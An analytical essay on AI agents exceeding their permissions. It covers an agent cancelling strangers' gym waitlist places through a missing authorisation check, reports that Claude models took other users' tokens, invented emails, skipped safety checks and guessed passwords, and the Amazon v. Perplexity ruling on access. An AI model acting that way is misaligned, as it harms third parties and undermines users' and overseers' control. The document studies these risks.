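Large numbers of agents matter here because a Pilates waitlist is worth very little to a criminal, so a missing check could sit in the software for years without causing harm. An agent can come across it while running an errand. Engadget reports that Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation for AI safety, made a similar point to ABC. He said the online world relies on software full of vulnerabilities, and that this stops working once capable agents operate in it at scale and speed.

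### Who answers for it under Australian law

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer and law-firm partner, told ABC that only a legal person can be liable and that software is not one, which rules out the agent. Liability could still fall on Bird, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic, or the gym and its software vendor, and The Next Web found little settled law for deciding among them.

Bird is the obvious person to hold responsible. He gave the agent its access and its task, and he got the better place in the queue. In his defence, he neither ordered the cancellation nor knew of it beforehand, and he tried to reverse it. Slashdot readers compared the case to driving. One said that the driver, not the manufacturer, is responsible for reckless driving. Another replied that the manufacturer is at fault if a driver presses the brake and the car speeds up. They disagreed mostly about what Bird had asked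 the agent to do, and it is unclear whether he asked for information or for an advantage over other members.

The user's state of mind would matter more in a criminal case than in a civil one. One reader, who didn't claim to be a lawyer, wrote that Australia's criminal code covers unauthorised modification of data even if nothing protected the data, and has a separate offence for restricted data. Another objected that most crimes require a guilty mind, so a user who meant no harm would be negligent at most, and negligence usually leads to a civil claim. If the second reader is right, there may be nobody to convict when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, because the user had no intent and the law doesn't recognise the agent as capable of intent.

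That defence would have worked only for the first cancellation. If Bird had read the message about the missing check and replied, "Good, now do the other two," he would have known that the agent was cancelling strangers' places and that the system was never meant to allow it. The requests to the server would have differed only in their reservation numbers, but he could hardly have claimed that the result was an accident.

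A case against OpenClaw's developers would probably start with their program cancelling a stranger's place without first asking the user. They could answer that Bird chose how much freedom to give it, though nobody has reported his settings. Anthropic's model chose the action. The company had found before release that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without permission, which makes it harder to call the behaviour unforeseeable. But Anthropic could not have known which checks each gym had left out.

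The vendor was in the best position to prevent the cancellation, because one well-known check would have blocked the request no matter who sent it. The vendor's carelessness wouldn't necessarily excuse anyone else, since more than one party can be at fault for the same loss.

The removed member lost only a place on a waitlist, and it's hard to imagine them suing over that. The law will probably stay unsettled until an agent cancels someone else's hospital appointment or visa interview.

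The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency that advises on cyber security, published a statement the day after ABC's report. It accepted ABC's account and did not say who was responsible. It said the agent had achieved the user's task in an unintended way, without his explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. Its earlier guidance on agents had warned of the same thing. That guidance also warned that responsibility becomes extremely complicated to assign when several models work together, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026). Bird used only one agent and one model, and the lawyers still had no clear answer about who was responsible.

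The Directorate advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to avoid giving them broad access. This would not have helped Bird much, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task and became risky only when the agent found the flaw. Bird said the episode had taught him to use the agent responsibly. Engadget objected that he could hardly have been expected to add "without hacking anything" to a request for a gym class.

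The Directorate also gave advice that fits this case better, recommending that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that might affect third-party services or other users. If OpenClaw had shown Bird the request and asked whether to cancel another member's place, he could have said no. The agent's software would have to ask for this approval, since the gym would have had no reason to add a confirmation box for cancelling a stranger's place. The prompts would also have to be rare enough that users still read them, and they would have to describe the action honestly, since Bird would probably have approved one that said only "Update waitlist?"

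The Directorate recommended that organisations that build online services scan their software for vulnerabilities, including with AI, and use "appropriate authentication processes" for users. Scanning might have found the missing authorisation check. The agent was probably using Bird's account, in which case better authentication would not have stopped the cancellation, because the service would still not have checked whether that account was allowed to make it.

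## Coding agents that look for another credential when access fails

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, often look for another way to get access when a service refuses their request. Developers tend to keep many credentials on their machines, including access tokens for the sites that store their code, so an agent can often find one. Like session cookies, most of these tokens are bearer credentials.

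Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes an incident from an internal log. An agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other API tokens without asking the user for permission. (Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords and tokens in them.) Anthropic objects that those tokens could have been meant for a different task. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the agent found one that worked.

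An authentication error may only mean that a token has expired, which the user can fix by logging in again, or it may mean that someone has withdrawn access on purpose. An agent that looks for another token treats both cases as the same technical fault.

Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but it takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic distinguishes this from three other causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes, such as thinking that a shared database exists only for testing; prompt injection; and an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Overeager behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving and mostly is. A developer whose login fails might also search her files for a token, but she would know which tokens were hers.

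The same log contains overeager actions that didn't involve credentials. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although it might have been someone else's. In another case, a safety check stopped the agent from installing new software on live systems, so the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

### Tokens the user had not offered

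Anthropic had seen agents take credentials before it released Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Bird used. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and safety tests, gives two examples from staff who were trying out early versions.

In the first case, someone asked the model to make a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub access token, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

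In the second, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running. The model used the token to post a question to a chatbot in a public channel from its user's account.

The Slack case is easier to defend because the token was on a machine where the model had deliberately been given broad permissions, and the account was the user's own. Anyone who gives an agent that much access might expect it to use what it finds there. But the user's colleagues saw a message under the user's name that the user hadn't written, and access to a computer doesn't obviously include permission to post publicly as its owner.

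The GitHub case has no such defence. The user had asked for a pull request and the server accepted the token, so two of the four permissions were in place. The token's account was probably entitled to make pull requests too. But the account belonged to someone else, who had no part in the conversation, and GitHub would presumably have recorded the pull request as that person's work.

The model sometimes went ahead despite a clear warning. In one case it used a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required it to set an environment variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED, a warning presumably meant for human colleagues.

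Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of what Opus 4.6 did when staff used it in Claude Code. The check found occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was about as trustworthy in internal use as its predecessor.

A search for credentials can do damage even if the agent never uses what it finds. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a case in November 2026 in which a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for an internal human resources system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy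 of the project lacked the file, the assistant fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It later acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The engineer's team had told the assistant where to find one token, and probably no one had thought about what else the file contained. A permission system that sorts actions by whether they change anything, as Craft's does, classifies reading a file as harmless. But reading a file can do harm when its contents go to another company's servers.

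### What the model did when a task was impossible

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on tasks in a graphical interface. The testers made the intended solution to each task impossible and planted an obviously unwanted way to cheat, such as a hidden API endpoint or credentials that would get the model past a login page. The right response was to tell the user that the task couldn't be done.

Opus 4.6 took the planted opportunities slightly less often than Opus 4.5, the model before it, but it found other workarounds more often than earlier models did. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. When a web interface was broken, it often worked around it by running scripts in the page or calling unintentionally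 exposed APIs, although it had been instructed to use only the graphical interface.

Calling a site's API from a script in the page is a feature of Craft Agents, but it counted as misbehaviour in Anthropic's test because the testers had prohibited it.

Anthropic ran the tests with some instructions that encouraged overeager behaviour and some that discouraged it. Earlier models had behaved better when discouraged, but the instructions had surprisingly little effect on Opus 4.6, which still resorted to workarounds. People who ran it in a browser therefore couldn't rely on an instruction such as "use only the website" to keep it away from the site's private API. Clearer instructions did help in coding, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly.

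These tasks were artificial and had no legitimate solution. They show what the model did when it was stuck, but not how often it gets stuck in ordinary use, where most logins and buttons work.

### Later models

In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported results from a similar test with impossible tasks in a graphical interface. Opus 4.8 used workarounds less often than any earlier Claude model under every set of instructions, and instructions not to use them reduced the rate further.

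The behaviour persisted in Opus 4.8. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model tried to get around restrictions on which websites it could reach, sometimes successfully. An early version also tried to guess a computer's root password, which gives control of the whole machine. Overall, Opus 4.8 seemed to circumvent restrictions less often than the two models before it, but it circumvented limits on network requests about as often.

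Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports significantly less reckless behaviour. Monitoring again found occasional attempts to get around restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic says they aimed to finish the user's task. Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5, another of its 2026 models, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

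In one of the Opus 5 cases, an early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout from a service. When a service ends a session, the account holder is supposed to log back in. If an agent is using that person's session, the logout is another obstacle to finishing its task, and the account holder may not know it happened.

The rate of below 0.01% is per response, and an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and a task took 100 responses, about one task in a hundred would include such an attempt. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount, at least for attempts that the monitoring caught. The data also come from inside an AI company, where people probably give agents harder tasks and more access than most users do.

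A model that gives up sooner when a login fails could easily give up sooner on other things too. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it hesitated too much, stopped early and asked unnecessary questions. Some who tried Opus 5 said it did less than they had asked. Anthropic doesn't link these complaints to the fall in overeager behaviour, and they may have other causes.

### How often Claude Code did unrequested harm

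By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, an automated check makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

Both percentages refer to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a company's live database 7, and leaking its entire source code 10. The published rates count sessions where the user had not requested the harm and its severity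 was 7 or above. Anthropic says auto mode did better at every level of severity.

The rates for all sessions are presumably much lower, because flagged sessions are the suspicious ones. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flags, so nobody outside the company can calculate those rates.

The comparison between the two modes is also less reliable than it looks. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because they were working on a live database, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. The flagging could also have favoured auto mode. If an attempt blocked by auto mode was enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would include extra sessions in which nothing bad had happened. Finally, Anthropic was evaluating its own product in the article that announced auto mode as the default.

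We also can't learn much about borrowed credentials from the rates. The first scale measures damage, and an agent does very little damage when it uses a colleague's token to make a good pull request. The session would probably have scored well below 7, even though the colleague hadn't agreed to let the agent use the token.

### Agreeing to a result and agreeing to a method

A developer who asks an agent for a pull request has agreed to the ordinary steps involved, and she would be annoyed if it asked about each one. But she assumed the agent could log in. If it can't, her request is a poor guide to what she wants, because she hasn't thought about the alternatives. She might log in herself, or decide that the pull request can wait until Monday.

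Anthropic describes an incident from its own offices in which an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. Publishing it there would also have made the report available to whoever needed it, as the user had asked, but the user presumably expected that strangers wouldn't be able to read it.

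Some methods aren't the user's to approve. If the developer had told the agent to use any GitHub token it could find, she would have shared the blame, but her colleague still wouldn't have consented.

Under Anthropic's rule for auto mode, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. By that rule, Bird's question about the waitlist did not authorise any action.

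Applied literally, the rule would defeat the purpose of an agent, since people delegate a task to avoid choosing every step. In practice, Anthropic allows many routine steps without asking the user. Its definition of overeager behaviour is also looser than its rule, because it refers to what the user *would* approve. That is closer to how people judge a human assistant, who doesn't need permission to use the office printer. However, the agent has to guess what the user would approve when one of the possible guesses would let it finish the task.

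Having the agent ask first may not help much, because after enough prompts people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. It found that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in the August article it put the figure at 97%.

A careful user would accept 97 of 100 requests if those 97 were harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment. An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

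The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. But they would have to do much better for the prompts to be an effective safeguard. This also helps explain the 6.3% figure. In those sessions, the user had presumably either clicked to approve the harmful action or previously set a rule that allowed it, and a log would show consent in both cases.

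In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. For credentials, that would mean keeping them where the agent can't find them, or using ones limited to a single task.

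Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject them more often for seeming clumsy than for seeming dangerous. With a plan, users make one decision about how to do the work, rather than dozens about details when prompted for each command.

Approving a plan wouldn't have covered the missing GitHub login, because nobody knew about it when the work began. When the method had to change, the agent could have asked a single question: "I'm not logged in to GitHub, and I've found a token that belongs to someone else. Do you want to log in?" A developer might see a question like that once a week, and she could answer it without knowing what any command does. If she is instead shown a line of code with a token in it, as the fifty-first prompt of the afternoon, she will very likely click yes.

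### When the employer has not agreed

At work, a user can agree to a method that her employer has ruled out. In a second case from TechRadar's November report, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve information from Confluence, where companies keep internal documents. The company's official connector, built on the Model Context Protocol (a standard for linking agents to other software), appeared to keep the assistant away from certain pages. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it would.

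The employee suggested the method, so this wasn't overeager behaviour in Anthropic's sense. Services issue API tokens so that outside software can connect, so this wasn't a private API either. Such tokens usually carry the user's own rights, and if this one did, the employee could have read the same pages in a browser. All four permissions may well have been in place: the user asked for the pages, the account was entitled to them, Confluence's terms presumably allow using its own tokens, and the server accepted the request.

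The four permissions describe a user with a personal account, such as a library card or a gym membership, so they leave out the employer's permission. At work, as with Inkeep's skill, the employer also has a say in which software may handle its documents. A company may let its staff read a page about a planned merger but not want the text sent to an outside AI service.

It isn't clear whether the company excluded these pages from the connector on purpose or someone set it up badly. As far as TechRadar reports, neither the employee nor the assistant raised the question, although the employee could have settled it by messaging the IT department. The assistant could at least have mentioned that the restriction might be deliberate.

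Both workplace cases come from NordLayer, a security vendor, which says its monitoring product AI Scout uncovered them. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* describes the product, which tracks how employees use AI and can block sensitive prompts. TechRadar introduces Vakaris Noreika, who comments on the incidents, as a cybersecurity expert, but he is also the vice president in charge of AI Scout's research and development. The report names neither employer, and nobody independent seems to have confirmed the accounts. The events are plausible, and Anthropic's own incidents resemble the first. But two cases chosen by a vendor aren't enough to tell how common such incidents are.

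Noreika says that "every company has rules, but agents simply don't know them", because they haven't been through the company's training like employees have. He adds that agents don't retain rules between sessions and sometimes break even specific instructions. Not knowing the rules explains only part of the problem. An agent that doesn't know which pages are off limits may well connect to them by mistake. But the employee with the API token had presumably been through the company's training, and Opus 4.6 used the internal tool despite the warning in the variable's name.

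Anthropic lets organisations add rules to Claude Code that stay in force even if an employee asks for an exception. These rules only cover agents that the company manages, and an employee can still open a different assistant. The company could enforce its decision more firmly in Confluence by controlling who may create API tokens, if its version has that setting. TechRadar also advises companies to provide approved routes instead of relying only on restrictions that employees can get around. In the Confluence case, that could have meant adding the missing pages to the connector or telling the employee why they weren't there.

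## Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who accesses the website

In the Confluence case, it wasn't clear whether the company had meant to keep the assistant away from those pages. Amazon, however, explicitly told Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet browser, that it did not want Comet's agent in its store. Perplexity's users kept sending the agent there, and Amazon sued in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the August 2026 decision as the first by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges based their decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and they concluded that the customer had.

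The agent in Amazon v. Perplexity clicked through Amazon's ordinary pages rather than calling private APIs. The case still matters for private APIs because the judges paid close attention to which computer sent the requests.

### What counts as unauthorised access

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, enacted in 1986. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists what a company must show to win such a suit. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet) without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, and obtained information by doing so. The access must also have caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The same wording defines a crime, so an interpretation that lets a company sue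 may also let a prosecutor bring charges.

Two earlier rulings shaped the dispute. One was *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his login gave him access to those records for his work. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their authorised access if they get information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not if they get information they are allowed to see and use it for an improper purpose.

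By that test, a team leader who reads her own team's sick-leave records out of curiosity may break her employer's rules but not the CFAA. If she opens another team's records, she may break both. The Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

The other ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block Power's computers, but Power kept accessing the site. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked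 by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their logins, and that access after such a letter is unauthorised.

The judges in *Power Ventures* gave the example of a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still throw the friend out if he arrives with a shotgun, because the customer's permission to open the box doesn't override the bank's right to decide who may be in the building.

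### How Comet shopped and what Amazon demanded

The Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. A customer who has logged in to Amazon in Comet can ask the browser's agent, which the court calls the Assistant, to find or buy a product. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the page, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant therefore can't work wholly independently. It needs the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

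Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves. Browsers normally send each request with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser and its version. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the events alleged in Amazon's complaint. Amazon told Perplexity that all agents had to act transparently in its store and that Comet's agent was not permitted. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter in October.

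In that letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Perplexity replied that credentials stayed on users' computers and never reached its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both companies could be right, since terms can reserve rights that the software doesn't use.

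In a public statement, Amazon argued that apps offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It said that food delivery apps already do this with restaurants, and online travel agencies with airlines. But a delivery app normally deals with the restaurant under its own name. Comet's agent used the customer's browser and account, so its activity looked to Amazon like the customer's own shopping. This was Amazon's main complaint, though Perplexity could cite it as evidence that it was only providing a browser.

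Perplexity also had little reason to identify its agent once Amazon had said it would not allow the agent on its website. A user-agent string would have been useful to both companies if Amazon had been willing to allow agents that followed certain rules. Because Amazon was not, it could have used the string to identify which requests to refuse.

Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about showing advertisements, which agents don't look at, than about making shopping easier. Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents. These motives help explain why the companies went to court, but they don't change the legal question.

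### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted the order, barring Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of the store, as Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reported. Closely following *Power Ventures*, she found that Amazon was likely to show that it hadn't authorised the access, and she didn't think the customers' permission changed that.

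About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order until the court could consider the matter properly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

Kieran McCarthy, who writes about the law on collecting data from websites, argued in a June post, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, that Chesney had missed what was new about the case. In his view, she had treated Comet like any other unwanted automation, although an agent acts as the user's delegate as well as collecting data.

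Several organisations supported Perplexity on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, filed another. The Knight Institute argued that journalists and researchers also study online platforms with automated tools, and that users often volunteer access to their accounts for this. If Amazon's reading of the CFAA was right, a platform might be able to use a hacking law against people investigating it.

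At oral argument in June, the judges seemed sceptical of Perplexity's claim that its agent gained authorised access through its users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a report republished by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reported that one judge also worried about the unintended consequences of upholding the ban.

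### Why the court decided that the user had accessed Amazon

On 4 August, the three judges vacated, or cancelled, the injunction in an opinion written by Judge Milan Smith. Chesney had concentrated on whether Amazon had authorised the access. The appeals court first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, so they needed to know who had entered. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how they traced a request. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon's servers. After the page reaches the user's computer, the Assistant analyses it and exchanges messages with Perplexity.

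Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers through the Assistant. According to Bristows' *Agentic AI*, Amazon said the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, which then acted autonomously in the account like "an efficient human shopper". ZwillGen reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features such as autofill, which enters a user's address into a form. Autofill is a weak comparison, since it doesn't decide which product to buy. But the court agreed with Perplexity on the main point, that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

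The Assistant couldn't be the one who accessed Amazon's computers either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be. That left the user as the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

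The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon's site illegally, as Amazon argued, its users might be committing a crime by helping it. The court's reading protects users because it treats them as the ones accessing the site, using the access to their own accounts that Amazon had already given them.

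As a three-judge panel, the court could not overrule *Power Ventures*, but it pointed out that the earlier judges had concentrated on authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's agent was more active than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the website.

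Amazon also relied on California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly and covers causing it. The judges still asked which person had accessed the computer or caused the access, and they reached the same answer.

Finally, they considered who would be harmed with or without an injunction. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it rested partly on the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them either, although researchers had already published security flaws in Comet. An injunction, however, would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, Smith wrote, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

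### How far the technical facts can carry the argument

The court's account of the technology seems sound, but the route of a request doesn't by itself determine who accessed a website. Suppose a criminal infects someone's computer with a program that takes screenshots, sends them to the criminal's server and receives instructions for using the victim's bank account. The criminal's server never contacts the bank, but nobody would conclude that only the victim had accessed the bank's website.

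The obvious difference is that Comet's users ask for what the agent does. The court's conclusion therefore depends on both the request coming from the user's machine and the user having directed the task. That combination is persuasive when a customer asks the agent to buy a particular brand of coffee, but less so when she asks it to "sort out the kitchen" and it chooses forty products over the next hour.

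Judge Tung's key analogy also remains a problem. If a customer let a friend in another city control her computer, the friend would see her screen and send back clicks, and the friend's computer might never contact Amazon directly. Most people would still say the friend had used her Amazon account. The court could answer that the friend is a person making each decision, while nobody at Perplexity decides which coffee to order. That answer would make the software's role in the decisions matter at least as much as the route of the request.

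Supporters of the ruling put more weight on the user's role. EFF called the result legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. This reasoning fits most software. A company that makes a web browser doesn't visit every website its customers open, even though it designed the browser to load pages and remember passwords.

*Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, had criticised Amazon's claims on a different ground. It argued that they didn't fit the CFAA after *Van Buren*, because the law wasn't designed for what are essentially breaches of contract. This argument would protect Comet even if Perplexity had accessed Amazon, but it is harder to apply to the barrier of August 2025. Amazon had tried to block the agent as well as prohibit it, and a technical block looks much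 more like a closed gate than a contract term does. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide whether getting past the barrier made the access unauthorised, since it had already found that the access wasn't Perplexity's.

For the same reason, the ruling doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. Comet had three of the four permissions: the user had made the request, the account was entitled to shop, and the server accepted Comet's requests once Perplexity had updated the browser. It lacked permission under Amazon's terms. Chesney held that this probably made the access unlawful, while the appeals court held that Perplexity was probably the wrong defendant. *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does access the website.

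Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's post on his blog, was more ambivalent. He worried that websites would put up so many contractual barriers that people could be liable just for failing to check whether they were allowed to visit. But Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and he asked why the law shouldn't support that. Server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but he thinks they will claim more than they should.

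### Three variations

No court has ruled on the following variations, so what follows is analysis and not law.

Suppose a customer asks Comet's agent for a list of everything she bought on Amazon last year. The agent could open each page of her order history, or it could send requests from within the page to the private API that supplies the data. Her browser sends the requests in both cases. Under the August 2026 reasoning, she is therefore still the one accessing Amazon, and calling the API gives Perplexity no more access to Amazon's servers than opening the pages does.

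Calling the API directly could affect whether her access is authorised. If the agent asks for 100 of her own orders when the page shows 20, it gets only data she is allowed to see. But if it changes an order number and the server returns a stranger's order, she has received information that any sensible policy would bar her from seeing. The server had no working check, so no technical gate was closed. *Van Buren* left open whether a rule can be a gate if no software enforces it, and whether she exceeded her authorised access depends partly on that question. She would have a good defence if she didn't know what the agent was doing, since the CFAA requires intent.

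If Perplexity copied the customer's cookie to its own server, its computers would contact Amazon directly, and Comet would lose the fact that distinguished it from Power. The customer's permission might be enough until Amazon objected, because the judges in *Power Ventures* accepted that Power arguably had permission at first. It probably wouldn't be enough after a cease-and-desist letter. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use.

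Copying the cookie gives the company more power, because closing the customer's laptop no longer ends the agent's access. The distinction looks arbitrary because she might notice no change when she gives the same instruction and receives the same coffee.

A cloud agent such as ChatGPT Agent could raise the same problem even if nobody copies anything, because its requests come from a computer the user doesn't own. Despite its security risks, agentcookie may be safer under this ruling, because the user owns the second Mac that receives the cookies.

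Craft's agent may switch from clicking to calling a site's private API directly without asking the user. If Comet's agent did the same, the customer would have accessed Amazon by a method she had never heard of. This hardly matters while the agent reads her own orders, since she meant to look at them. If it reads a stranger's order, private information has leaked, but perhaps nobody has intentionally accessed it, because the customer didn't intend to, the agent isn't a person, and Perplexity's servers haven't contacted Amazon.

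The first cancellation in the gym case left the same gap. A court could narrow it by ruling that a company controls an agent if the company's servers choose the method. That would be reasonable, because the less the user decides, the harder it is to call the result her act. It would also give companies a reason to make their agents ask the user first.

### What the ruling left open

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of access in these laws and to the evidence they had about Comet. Shumaker, another law firm, points out that they declined to decide whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have accessed Amazon's servers itself. They also left open claims under tort law, which covers harm outside a contract. Because they were reviewing a temporary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

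The court said little about the users it had just named as the people accessing the website. Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring its hacking claims against them. A customer who stays within her own account has a strong defence, since Amazon gave her the login and *Van Buren* protects people who use information they are allowed to access for a purpose the owner dislikes. Her defence would be weaker if Amazon had closed her account and she got back in anyway. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate users' access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent might breach her contract with Amazon without violating the CFAA. Amazon seems unlikely to sue its customers, but it could suspend their accounts.

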